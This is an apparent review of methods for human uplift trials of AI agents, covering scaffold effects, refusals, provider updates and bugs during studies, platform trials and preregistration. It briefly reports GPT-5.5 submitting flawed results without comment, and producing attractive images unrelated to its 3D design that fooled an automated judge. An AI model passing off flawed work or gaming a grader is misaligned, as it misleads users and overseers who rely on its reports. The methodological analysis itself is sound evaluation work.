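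Lee and colleagues think that even someone unfamiliar with the software might prevent many failures by checking the work and asking questions. That seems plausible for Grok, which stated its mistaken assumption, but less so for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 sometimes submitted a flawed result without comment even though the flaw was visible in its output, and a novice would probably have accepted the result.

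Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. On most of the tasks involving viral proteins, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, probably two of the most capable models in the group, either refused or were stopped by filters, so their low scores on those tasks are a poor measure of their ability. The ReAct agents also stopped at the first refusal, while a person might rephrase the request, switch to another model or give up.

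Suppose an agent refuses six of ten attempts and succeeds in three of the other four. Its success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. The 30% rate estimates how often a user who tries once with safeguards on would succeed. The 75% rate is closer to a measure of ability, but it will be too high if the agent refused the harder attempts. If an evaluator reports both rates and the number of refusals, readers can use the rate that fits what they want to estimate.

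### Several models in several scaffolds

Testing one model in two scaffolds shows whether the scaffold matters for that model. To learn whether another model responds the same way, researchers have to run every model in every scaffold. Yao and colleagues did this with office and software tasks. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did it with research questions that require web browsing and reading files. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used retail customer service, with another model playing the customer, and *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules.

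| Study | Models × scaffolds | One model's score in a worse and a better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 25.9 and 65.1 (Qwen3.8-27B) |
| Starace | 5 × 3 | 56% and 84% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | 3 × 4 | 40% and 67% (GPT-4o) |
| *The Harness Is the Model* | 4 × 5 | 82.1% and 93.6% (Qwen3.8-flash-next) |

These differences are among the largest in each study. For nine of the ten models that Yao and colleagues tested, the best and worst scaffolds were only 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The GPT-4o difference amounts to four tasks out of 15.

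The 28-point gap Starace found for Opus 4.7 excludes runs that failed because of a software error at the model's provider. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The weakest scaffold also had no text editor and used a different web tool from the other two, so the gap combines the effects of tools and scaffold.

*Harness-Bench* shows that a scaffold's effect can depend strongly on the model. Six of the seven scaffolds gave the best score for at least one model. Goose was best for two models but gave Qwen3.8-27B its worst score. If the effects of model and scaffold were additive, the averages for Qwen and Goose would predict a score of about 50, but the pairing scored 25.9.

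*MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a method for dividing the variation in a table of such scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold, their interaction and chance differences between repeated runs. Applied to the 70 average scores for general tasks in *Harness-Bench*, the method attributes about 51% of the variation to the model, 11% to the scaffold and 38% to the interaction. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so the interaction figure includes chance. Without Qwen, the model's share rises to 71% and the interaction's falls to 17%, which is still more than the scaffold's own share. It therefore makes more sense to look for scaffolds that suit the model in the trial than for a single best scaffold.

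The size of the scaffold effect also depends on which scaffolds researchers choose. In a smaller experiment with three models and three scaffolds, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that changing the model within one scaffold moved scores by only 2.5 to 5.0 points. In six of nine comparisons, changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models. But the scaffolds were chosen to differ sharply, and one was a basic loop, so they don't represent an ordinary user's choices.

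Public leaderboards offer evidence about scaffolds that teams really built. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analyzed 134 entries for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 depending on the scaffold, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries were within 8.8 points of each other. Nobody assigned scaffolds at random, and some teams may have put in more work or tuned their software more closely to the model, so the range doesn't measure the scaffold's causal effect.

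Scaffolds matter less for some outcomes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that they had small average effects on safety benchmarks when the question format stayed the same. This may be because a model can decline a harmful request or answer a question honestly without using tools, while finding information on the web or repairing a program requires many actions. In trials, scaffolds will probably have larger effects on long practical tasks than on answering questions.

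The evidence is mixed on whether these effects shrink as models improve. Yao and colleagues found less variation among the stronger models. Starace predicted the same pattern but didn't find it on the harder questions, where the most capable Claude model gained the most from structured scaffolds. If failed runs are counted as wrong answers, Starace's data show no clear pattern. Evaluators have no good reason yet to assume that a newer model will do equally well in any scaffold.

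### When the model and scaffold change together

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete paid freelance projects, such as designing jewelry or producing an advertisement. Its 240 projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

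Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is an increase from about 10 projects to about 38. (Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's result as 16.1% in July, and the benchmark's own page has since published the lower figure.)

The scaffold and tools changed along with the model. Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Cowork. Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, which the evaluators had modified to let the agent operate programs with a mouse and keyboard. A second agent criticized each piece of work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had up to 24 hours and $150 for each project.

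Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the setup requires testing both models in both setups. The benchmark has published results only for Opus 4.6 in the old setup and Fable 5 in the new one. If Opus 4.6 would have scored 8% in the new setup, then about a third of the 11.6-point gain came from the setup and the rest from the model. If Fable 5 would have scored 14% in the old setup, then the new setup added less than 2 points to its score. Both could be true if the setup helps one model more than the other, and then there is no single correct way to divide the gain.

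The comparison between Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 comes closer to isolating the model's effect because both used the new scaffold. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. However, the Center for AI Safety gave Opus 4.8 a smaller budget, $50 per project, because Fable 5 costs more per token. The budget could account for some of the remaining 7.5-point difference.

When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the benchmark's human judges with an automated one, the automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. GPT-5.5 had sometimes produced an attractive image that didn't come from its 3D design, and a judge had to open the design file to notice. The automated judge still ranked the models almost correctly, which might be good enough for choosing which configurations to test further. But a scaffold with a built-in critic may become better at satisfying an automated judge than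 at satisfying people, so evaluators should have people grade a sample from every scaffold.

### Screening configurations before a human trial

A trial designer screening two scaffolds, each with and without code execution and with and without web browsing, would have eight combinations to test. Running each on 100 harmless tasks that resemble the trial's would take 800 attempts and cost about $200 at Harness-Bench prices. The designer could then estimate the main effects of scaffold, code execution and browsing to within about 7 percentage points each, by comparing 400 attempts with the other 400.

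If code execution changed success by 20 percentage points, the scaffold by 12 and browsing by 2, the designer could vary only code execution and the scaffold, and give everyone the same browsing permission. The trial would then need four agent arms instead of eight. The designer should first check the effect of browsing within each of the four combinations of code execution and scaffold, because browsing could help in one and hurt in another even if its average effect is near zero. Those comparisons have only 100 attempts on each side, so they are accurate to within about 14 points and may need more runs.

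The designer also has to check that the agents had different tools in practice. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) ran two commercial coding agents with all their tools, with only a command line, and with only code execution. For one of them, OpenAI's Codex CLI, it enforced the limits through instructions in the prompt. The agent complied almost fully, using its file-editing tool 344 times when it had permission, and 7 and 4 times under the two restrictions. But an agent with a command line can also edit files by typing commands, so removing the editing tool may not prevent it from editing.

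On some tasks, an agent has a tool but doesn't use it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes removing such a task from a comparison because both versions of the agent had in effect received the same treatment. It warns against dropping tasks after seeing which version won. The safest approach is to write the exclusion rule before the first run and also report the results with every task included.

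Tests are more useful when they record why attempts failed as well as how many did. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models in four scaffolds on six benchmarks. They separated runs that ended normally with gradable work from runs that crashed, stopped early or produced unusable output. A scaffold that finishes more runs than another could still be worse at solving the task. A trial designer may be able to repair a scaffold that solves problems but often crashes, whereas one that reliably finishes with wrong answers may be no use to a novice.

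Small differences in the ranking deserve little weight. Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by only about 2.5 percentage points and barely changed the average score. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two neighboring entries in the top thirty of their leaderboard. Screening is most useful for catching a severe mismatch, such as Qwen with Goose. Among configurations with similar scores, the designer can choose one that novices could obtain and operate. Starace recommends that a team with little money run at least one alternative scaffold, which can reveal whether a result depends heavily on the first.

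### Why the ranking may change when novices take part

People can repair some agent failures more easily than others, so agents may rank differently when tested with people than when tested alone. Suppose agent A succeeds alone on 50% of tasks and gives a confident wrong answer on the rest. Agent B succeeds alone on 40%, but in half of its failures it stops and asks a question that a novice can answer. If B then succeeds in two-thirds of those cases, its success rate with a novice is 60%. If the novice can't recognize A's mistakes, A stays at 50% and ranks below B.

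Benchmarks rarely reward an agent for asking questions, since usually nobody is there to answer. The customer-service tests are an exception because a model plays the customer, but a simulated customer doesn't get tired, misread an answer or quit. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, people did better when the agent could call on them, but a designer who had tested that function without people might have dropped it.

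People who can program probably need an agent's code execution less than people who can't, so screening might show a moderate average benefit that neither group actually gets. A powerful tool could also help novices less than expected if it produces work they can't check or leads to refusals they don't know how to respond to.

Scaffolds can also rank differently in the trial than on the screening tasks if the tasks differ. LatchBio, a biology software company, compared Claude Code with an open-source scaffold called Pi, using Claude Opus 4.8 in both. *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks* reports that Pi scored 4.6 points higher on short tasks and Claude Code scored 4.8 points higher on long ones. The company attributes the differences to how each scaffold prompts the model to plan and check its work. Chance could explain the gap on the long tasks,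 which was 16 passes against 13 out of 63, according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*. Even so, five-minute tasks are a poor basis for choosing the scaffold for an eight-week trial.

The crossed studies tested only agents, so they can't show how often such reversals happen with people. A designer could begin to find out by giving one arm of the trial a configuration that worked but scored poorly in screening. If novices do as well with it as with the highest-scoring configuration, screening scores poorly predict what helps them, at least for that task.

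## When the model or its software changes during a study

After choosing a configuration, researchers still have to deliver the same one to every participant throughout the study. Intervention fidelity is the degree to which the treatment delivered matches the one the study specified. A drug company can make one batch of pills and store it for the whole trial, but most uplift studies use an AI system controlled by a company that may change it on any day, often without an announcement.

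Paskov and colleagues identified nine methodological problems from their 16 interviews in July and August 2025. They class only one, intervention fidelity, as specific to language models, with little or no precedent in earlier trials. That may be slightly too strong, since surgeons also change during a trial, though not all at once.

In their main example, the researcher planning a cybersecurity study saw refusals increase while the model's name stayed the same. When the team began designing the study, the public models could run code and install Python tools in their own environments. By the time of the interview, the team had lost access to the earlier snapshot. The researcher concluded that the model had been updated, though a stricter filter in front of an unchanged model would look the same from outside. Either way, a team that didn't notice such a change during a three-month study would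 be comparing results from two different treatments.

### Changes that reach everyone and changes that reach some people

Paskov and colleagues think the comparison between arms may still be valid if a change reaches all participants at once. The comparison then estimates the effect of access to a changing system over a particular period, rather than the effect of one fixed model. They worry more about a change that reaches only some participants, because people in the same arm then receive different treatments at the same time.

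The harm from an uneven change depends on the comparison. In a trial of an agent against no agent, the result by VanderWeele and Hernan still applies, so the difference between the arms estimates the effect of a policy even if only half of the agent arm received an update. Comparisons between two agents are more vulnerable. Suppose one arm uses a company's coding agent, which normally gives a 60% success rate, and the other uses the same model through the company's chat website, which gives 40%. If a faulty update lowers the agent's rate to 50% for the whole study, the researchers will report that the agent adds 10 points instead of its usual 20.

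### New models during the Active Site trial

The AI arm of the Active Site trial began on June 26, 2025 with models that included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-5 became available on August 7 (their day 28) and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18 (their day 35). These day numbers appear to count sessions, because August 7 was the 43rd calendar day of the trial, and counting weekdays back from the 39th and last session, on August 22, gives the same two numbers. GPT-5 was therefore available for at most 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for at most five.

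An invented example shows what this does to an average. Suppose the older models raise the success rate by 5 points and GPT-5 raises it by 20, and each contributes in proportion to the sessions in which it was the best model available. Ignoring Opus 4.1, the trial would find

(27 × 5 + 12 × 20) ÷ 39 ≈ 9.6 points

The average effect of 9.6 points is nearly twice the effect of the older models and less than half the effect of GPT-5. It would also be 9.6 points if the older models added nothing and GPT-5 added 31, so a reader can't tell from the average alone which model to worry about.

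Participants' actual exposure to a new model only loosely follows its release date. They could switch models whenever they liked, so one person might have moved to GPT-5 on its first day and another might never have opened it. Their total use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The tasks also opened at different times. RNA measurement became available at session 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of that task's 17 sessions, but it couldn't help with cell culture for anyone who had finished that task in July. A new model may also do little for a participant who settled on a bad plan weeks earlier and doesn't think to ask again.

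Comparing the two arms only after August 7 wouldn't reliably isolate GPT-5's effect, because the people still working on a task by then were those who hadn't yet succeeded at it. In cell culture, the AI arm succeeded sooner on average. So although random assignment made the arms comparable in June, the people left in the AI arm by August may have been weaker than those left in the internet arm.

The trial randomized all 153 people in a single batch, so everyone in the AI arm had completed the same number of sessions when GPT-5 arrived. The new model's effect is therefore mixed with the effect of that experience. If some participants had started a month later, they would have used GPT-5 as beginners, and the researchers could have begun to separate the two effects.

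The arms finished the core sequence at similar rates, so the late additions can't have helped many people finish who would otherwise have failed. This is only weak evidence about how much GPT-5 would have helped if it had been available from the first session.

### How deployed systems have changed

A model can also get worse while its name stays the same. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) states that a bug degraded responses to a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests between August 5 and September 4, 2025. The Active Site trial offered Sonnet 4 models, and its last 14 sessions fell in that period. No published evidence shows that any participant received a degraded answer, but researchers who tracked only model releases would miss the possibility.

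One of three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's models sent requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, these requests made up 16% of Sonnet 4 traffic, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another bug corrupted some answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days. Symptoms differed across the three kinds of hardware that Anthropic uses to run its models.

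The routing fault did not affect all users equally. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while the rates were far lower for people who reached the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. In a trial, a fault like this would give a few participants a much worse assistant and leave most of the others unaffected, a difference that an average error rate across all requests would hide.

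The software around a model changes more often than the model. Anthropic reported that the three changes behind the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code began and ended on different dates. The table applies those dates to an imaginary trial that ran from March 1 to April 24, in which a participant used Claude Opus 4.6 and never changed the settings.

| Dates in 2026 | What the participant would have received |
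|---|---|
| March 1–3 | High reasoning effort |
| March 4–25 | Medium reasoning effort |
| March 26–April 6 | Medium effort, and loss of earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| April 7–9 | High effort, with the same loss of reasoning |
| April 10–15 | High effort |
| April 16–19 | High effort, with an instruction to keep replies short |
| April 20–24 | High effort |

In eight weeks, this person would have used five different configurations under one model name. Two participants could also have had different agents on the same afternoon, because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Somebody who took a long lunch would then have had a more forgetful agent than somebody who worked straight through. Participants could have changed the effort setting themselves, but most of Anthropic's users kept the new default even after the company added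 notices about it.

A research team would have struggled to notice any of this. Anthropic began investigating in early March, and at first neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Some staff were using a different build from the public one.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its own coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week of full-time work that found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages in the middle of an answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were also growing long enough for the scaffold to replace the conversation with a summary, and tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. Sessions grew longer partly because of how people used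 Codex, so a study participant's agent can perform differently in week eight than in week one because the participant has started to hold longer conversations.

Some of the differences the Codex team found were harmless. For example, the text describing the agent's tools contained two extra line breaks, which the team concluded had no effect on performance. A study can ignore such a difference. Another update left scores unchanged on several evaluations but reduced token use by about 10%. That reduction would not matter in a study with no token limit, but it could in one with a tight limit.

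The investigation also missed a slowdown that a developer, Fitch, later traced to a Codex release of October 1, 2025. That release stopped passing certain settings from the user's computer to the programs the agent launched, and affected programs often ran very slowly instead of failing with a clear error. OpenAI merged the fix on January 9, 2026, a hundred days later. A participant in a timed study would have experienced this as a slow agent, and the researchers might have blamed the model.

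Safeguards also change. Bede (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, complains that Claude's guardrails fluctuate "even for the same model release", and that Claude refused elementary questions about DNA in the same week that it freely discussed more sensitive subjects. A newer version, Opus 5.5, refused a research question that Opus 5 had answered. These are one user's observations, but they match the cybersecurity researcher's experience. Such fluctuations would be a problem in a study of novices, because a participant who is refused on Monday may not try again on Thursday, when the model would answer the same question.

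A model can also become unavailable during a study. Providers retire old versions, and governments can block access, as when the US export-control order of June 2026 shut off Claude Fable 5. A trial using that model would have had to pause or let its participants continue with a different one.

### Keeping the system fixed

The most direct remedy is a snapshot, a fixed version of a model that the provider agrees not to change. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, attach identifiers to whole configurations as well as models, and give researchers access through secure environments if public release would be risky. This may cost little, but it makes researchers dependent on the company whose product they are testing. They also need the company's cooperation while planning the trial, before anyone knows how long it will take.

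A model snapshot usually doesn't hold constant everything that affects the answers. In 2025, bugs in the servers and the software running on them degraded answers from models whose weights had not changed. Filters can also sit outside the model. Researchers therefore have reason to check the system themselves, for example by giving it the same harmless test tasks every week and comparing the scores.

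The formula for two arms shows roughly what such checks can detect. If the refusal rate on the test tasks rises from 5% to 20%, about 73 runs before and 73 after will usually reveal it. At the 25 cents per attempt that Yao and colleagues paid, each weekly round would cost about $18. Smaller changes cost much more to detect. A fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% needs about 2,940 runs per round, or $735. The test runs also have to match participants' use of the agent closely. A test that uses a different type of account may reach different servers, and one that finishes in ten minutes would never have triggered the bug in idle sessions.

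With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, researchers can run the system on their own computers, where nobody else can alter it. They need hardware and engineering time, and may have to accept a weaker model, though the gap may be small for some tasks. Bede compared four open-weight models with Opus 5 on a single biology research question, and an expert scored their answers between 60% and 85%, against 75% for Opus 5. One question is too few to establish that the models are equally good, and the comparison didn't test how well they help novices. Bede also reached the open models through an online service, which gives up part of the advantage because the hosting company can change its servers.

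A less drastic step is to keep only the scaffold constant. The three changes to Claude Code in 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, through which other software sends requests to the model. A team that ran its own scaffold and called the model through the API would have avoided all three changes, but not the bugs of 2025, which affected the API as well. The team also has to build and maintain the scaffold. Because novices elsewhere don't use that scaffold, the result is further from present-use uplift.

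Freezing a software version also preserves its faults. A team that had frozen its Codex version in October 2025 would have kept the slowdown for the entire study, even after the repaired release became available on January 9. It seems sensible to allow repairs of serious faults under a rule written in advance, and to apply each repair to all the agent arms at the same time.

### Measuring a change instead of preventing it

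Recording version identifiers doesn't prevent changes during a study, but it takes almost no effort and lets researchers find out later who had which version. Paskov and colleagues note that uplift studies produce unusually rich logs for this purpose. However, the identifier may stay the same when the provider changes something on its servers, and a model identifier doesn't cover the software around the model. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms users reported varied with when they used Claude Code and which features they relied on, although the model's weights had not changed.

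Even with perfect logs, a before-and-after comparison is not an experiment. If participants did better after an update, the reason could be the update, practice, or weaker participants dropping out.

Randomizing within time blocks protects a comparison from changes that take effect partway through a study. Suppose a team tests an agent without code execution in March and the same agent with it in April, and an update on April 1 raises everyone's success rate by 10 points. The team will credit code execution with 10 points that came from the update. If it instead randomly assigns half of each month's participants to each version, and the update helps both versions equally, both averages rise by 5 points and the difference between them stays the same. If the update helps only the agent that can run code, the study estimates the average effect of code execution over the two months.

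Time blocks lengthen recruitment, so more updates can occur during the study. They work better when each person takes part for a day than in eight-week trials, where one participant may use several versions. They also don't provide a precise estimate for each version. Testing whether code execution helped more after the update requires a larger sample because it is a test of an interaction.

When an important new model appears, researchers can add an arm for it and assign new recruits at random among the new model, the old model and the control. Medical researchers call a trial that adds and drops arms in this way a platform trial. For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, METR raises the similar idea of a "continuous" trial, which keeps recruiting participants as new models come out.

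The new arm needs concurrent controls, meaning control participants who joined during the same period. These invented success rates show why:

| Recruits | Control | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the study | 20% | 25% | Not yet available |
| Second half of the study | 30% | 35% | 45% |

The control arm's success rate rose from 20% in the first half of the study to 30% in the second, perhaps because search engines improved or the later recruits were more experienced. The newer model adds 15 points compared with its concurrent controls. If the researchers pooled all the controls, and the two halves were equally large, the control rate would be 25% and the newer model would appear to add 20 points. The success rate with the older model also rose by 10 points, but the model hasn't improved, because it adds 5 points over the concurrent controls in both halves.

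Concurrent controls are expensive because the team can't reuse the people it has already tested. Detecting the difference between 30% and 45% takes about 160 people in each arm, more than took part in the whole Active Site trial. The team may be tempted to drop the arm without AI and compare each new model only with the last one. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called the danger a "boiling frog" problem, in which a series of small steps hides a large total change.

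Companies could provide some of this evidence with little extra effort. Another interviewee pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway, and academics could use these phases as natural experiments. If a company chooses at random which accounts get a new version first, it has in effect randomized access to that version. During its investigation, OpenAI's team removed more than 60 feature flags, which developers use to turn changes on or off safely, and was removing 80 more. A researcher who knew which flags were on for each participant could analyze them as treatments. Otherwise, the flags create different versions of the product that the researcher can't tell apart.

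### Estimating an updated model's effect from an earlier trial

Running a new trial for every update is slow, so it would help to calculate what an old trial implies about a new model. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows when this is possible for decision-support tools, such as software that monitors hospital patients' vital signs and alerts staff to a possible infection. The calculation usually gives a range instead of a single number.

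Their method compares the outputs of the new model with those of the models in the trial, case by case. It assumes that a patient's result depends on the patient, on the output, and on how well the model performs in general, since staff pay more attention to a tool they trust. It also relies on three conditions:

- For any given output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse result.
- Some output is neutral, so that when the tool raises no alert, staff act as they would without it.
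- The result has a known minimum and maximum, such as 0% and 100% survival.

Suppose the trial tested one tool against no tool, and the updated tool is more accurate. For 40% of patients, the new tool gives no alert, and similar trial patients who got no alert had an 80% survival rate. That rate applies to the new tool too, because the absence of an alert is neutral. For another 40%, both tools give an alert, and survival with the old one was 70%. By the first condition, survival with the new tool can't be lower than that, so it could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. For the last 20%, the new tool gives an alert where neither arm of the trial had one, so survival could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

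The lower limit is 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 0 = 60%. The upper limit is 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 92%. Chen and Oberst prove that their limits can't be tightened without further assumptions, but a trial with more models can narrow them. If a second tool in the trial, also less accurate than the new one, had alerted staff to the last group and 65% of those patients had survived, the lower limit would rise to 73%. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models that give different outputs, which also lets researchers check the first two conditions by comparing results for patients for whom two tools gave the same output.

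Their simulation suggests that a higher benchmark score does not always mean more uplift. The more accurate of two updated tools saved fewer patients because it was good at spotting people whom clinicians were already watching, while the other alerted staff to people they would have missed.

The method works poorly for agents because it needs cases in which two models give the same output, and two agents almost never produce the same text or sequence of actions. If every output counts as new, the limits become 0% and 100%. Researchers could sort outputs into broad types, such as workable and unworkable plans in the DNA assembly task, but two workable plans may differ in how easily a novice can follow them.

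The conditions are also doubtful. A novice may be more likely to follow a wrong answer from a model that is usually right, so better general performance could make the result of that wrong answer worse. A refusal isn't neutral either, because the participant has spent time asking and may give up. The approach seems most useful for a narrow step with few possible answers, where the range it gives could show whether a new trial is worth the money.

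### Trials that finish after the next release

According to METR, a rigorous trial can take many weeks, while companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of a model's training to its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. A team of four had spent more than a year setting up the trial, although METR expects later trials to be faster because the researchers have learned how to run them.

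Hong and colleagues published their paper on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session and nearly eight months after the first. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month. If the trial had kept to the models of June 2025, its treatment would have been easier to describe and repeat, but even more out of date by publication. Adding GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made the AI arm more like what people outside the trial could use in August, but it also made the result harder to attribute to any one model.

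Whether to freeze the system or allow updates depends on the estimand. Measuring a component effect, such as the benefit of code execution, requires everything else to stay the same, so an old snapshot is better than a current product that keeps changing. Present-use uplift includes updates, because ordinary users receive them too. A study of a frozen system may soon underestimate best-configuration uplift, because people can switch to a stronger system. Results about open-weight models are partly protected from becoming outdated, because developers can't recall downloaded weights. Such a result stays relevant for as long as people use the model.

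METR suggests running large trials about twice a year, rather than for every release. Each would include several models and check whether the faster benchmarks still predict what happens with people. Companies would rely on those benchmarks between trials. Paskov and colleagues similarly suggest combining uplift results with forecasts and scenario analysis when a question changes faster than one study can answer it.

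This plan works only if mistakes can be corrected. If a September trial shows that a model released in June helps novices too much, a company that controls access can strengthen the safeguards. METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely, but accepts that this argument fails for releases that can't be reversed and for risks too large to tolerate until the next trial. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights would therefore need the trial's result before the release.

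## What study plans and reports should record

Anyone acting on a trial's result needs to know which configuration produced it, but published papers often leave this out. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began an audit because papers that named the same benchmark and the same model gave different scores. The cause could have been the scaffold, the sampling settings (which control how randomly a model chooses its words), a different subset of tasks or another version of the grading software. Readers often couldn't tell which from the published material. Readers of an uplift trial need the same information, as well as a record of what the participants did with the system.

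### What three proposals cover

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has the most detailed requirements for reporting configuration. Its 28 criteria, each worth up to one point, apply to reports on tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. On elicitation, a report earns half a point if it describes how evaluators prompted the model and states whether the model had tools or a scaffold. To earn the full point, it must also list the tools, describe the scaffold, and give the limits on time or tokens. Other criteria cover the exact model version, the active safeguards, and how much refusals affected the results. Developers must also predict how much the model's performance could improve with better elicitation and tools over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if they plan to publish the weights.

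The standard's first version acknowledges that it is not sufficient for uplift studies. It provisionally advises them to name the models, state whether safeguards were on and whether participants had extra tools or scaffolding, and describe participants' AI training and experience. That is too little detail for an agent, because in the earlier worked example "a scaffold with code execution" describes both the agent that added 15 points and the one that added 40.

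*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials with people, but none of its 33 guidelines is devoted to scaffolds or permissions. The relevant ones recommend logging what participants use, publishing the prompts given to the AI, and checking whether the conclusions depend on changes to the system during the study. Another recommends giving both arms the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the control arm. This could work for a writing assistant in a text editor, but a coding agent's interface does nothing with the AI disabled. The interface is also part of what people get in a study of present use.

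The principles also define four levels of openness for a study. At the first, researchers disclose what they did, and at the second, they share the data, code and materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that the shared material is complete and that the code runs. At the fourth, other researchers repeat the same analysis, try different reasonable analyses, or run the study again with new participants. Running a study again is especially difficult when it involves agents, because the provider may have retired the model. In that case, researchers can still reanalyze the data, but a new trial would test a different configuration.

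*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that researchers complete before they collect data. It covers experiments whose subjects are AI agents, such as studies of how agents negotiate, but most of its fields would also suit an uplift trial. Researchers give the exact model identifier, the date they accessed the model, the full text of every prompt, and limits on tokens, time and retries. They also state how many prompts and models they tried in pilots.

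| | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | *Principles and Guidelines* | Vaccaro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of study | Tests of models alone | Randomized trials with people | Experiments on AI agents |
| Model version | Version tested, and how it differs from the released one | Keep it fixed and report it | Exact identifier and access date |
| Tools and scaffold | List the tools and describe the scaffold | No separate guideline | Named as choices that researchers can exploit |
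| Safeguards | Those active, and any attempts to bypass them | No separate guideline | Decide in advance how to count refusals |
| Budgets | Limits on time or tokens | No separate guideline | Limits on tokens, time and retries |
| Changes during the study | Not covered | Check whether they affect the conclusions | Write decision rules in advance |

A team planning an uplift trial could combine the first proposal's detail about tools, the second's advice on people and the third's timing.

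### Choosing a configuration after seeing the results

The timing matters because a team that can choose its configuration late can often get the result it wants. Suppose a team tests the same agent in three sandboxes, which are closed-off computers where the agent runs its code. One has no internet access, one can reach a few approved sites, and one has full access. Each test compares 50 novices who have the agent with 50 who don't. The team doesn't know that the sandbox makes no difference. In every test, the true success rate is 20% without the agent and 35% with it, so the true uplift is 15 percentage points.

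The three results will still differ by chance, with the lowest averaging about 8 points and the highest about 22. A developer who wants the model to look safe could report the lowest, and a company selling the agent could report the highest. Each could give a sensible technical reason for its choice of sandbox. The range of results to choose from is wider when the settings do affect success.

Vaccaro demonstrates the problem using anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift toward a number just seen. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for handling unusual answers produced 2,430 versions of one experiment. Some showed stronger anchoring than people usually have, some showed none, and in others the estimates moved away from the number. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as confirmation of almost any conclusion.

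Trials with people are expensive, so few teams could run three and hide two. But running agents alone costs much less, so a team could test several configurations that way before choosing one for the trial, and readers might never know. Choosing the best performer is reasonable if the study measures uplift from the best configuration. It is misleading to choose the worst and call it typical, and readers can detect this only if the team reports which configurations it tried.

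Some economists doubt that preregistration helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can run it again. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a favorable result. The objection hardly applies to uplift trials, because readers can't recruit another 150 novices to check the result. A more serious problem is that a team could try many versions in private and register only the one that worked. A team asked for its pilot history could still lie, but any omission would then be a false statement that logs or colleagues could expose.

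### Deciding in advance how to handle updates

An update to the agent during a trial also lets researchers decide late in the study which periods to report. Suppose the control arm's success rate is 20% throughout, while the agent arm's is 26% before the update and 38% after it. With equal numbers of participants in each period, the uplift is 6 points before the update, 18 after it and 12 overall. A team could justify reporting only the first period because the system later changed, or only the second because it reflects the current product.

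A preregistered rule removes this choice. It could state that the main result includes everyone in their assigned arm, and that the team will report the two periods separately as secondary results. The main result is then 12 points. The rule also has to define what counts as an update, or the team could classify a change as a minor repair or a new system after seeing its effect. Anyone who has to judge a change should not know the results by arm.

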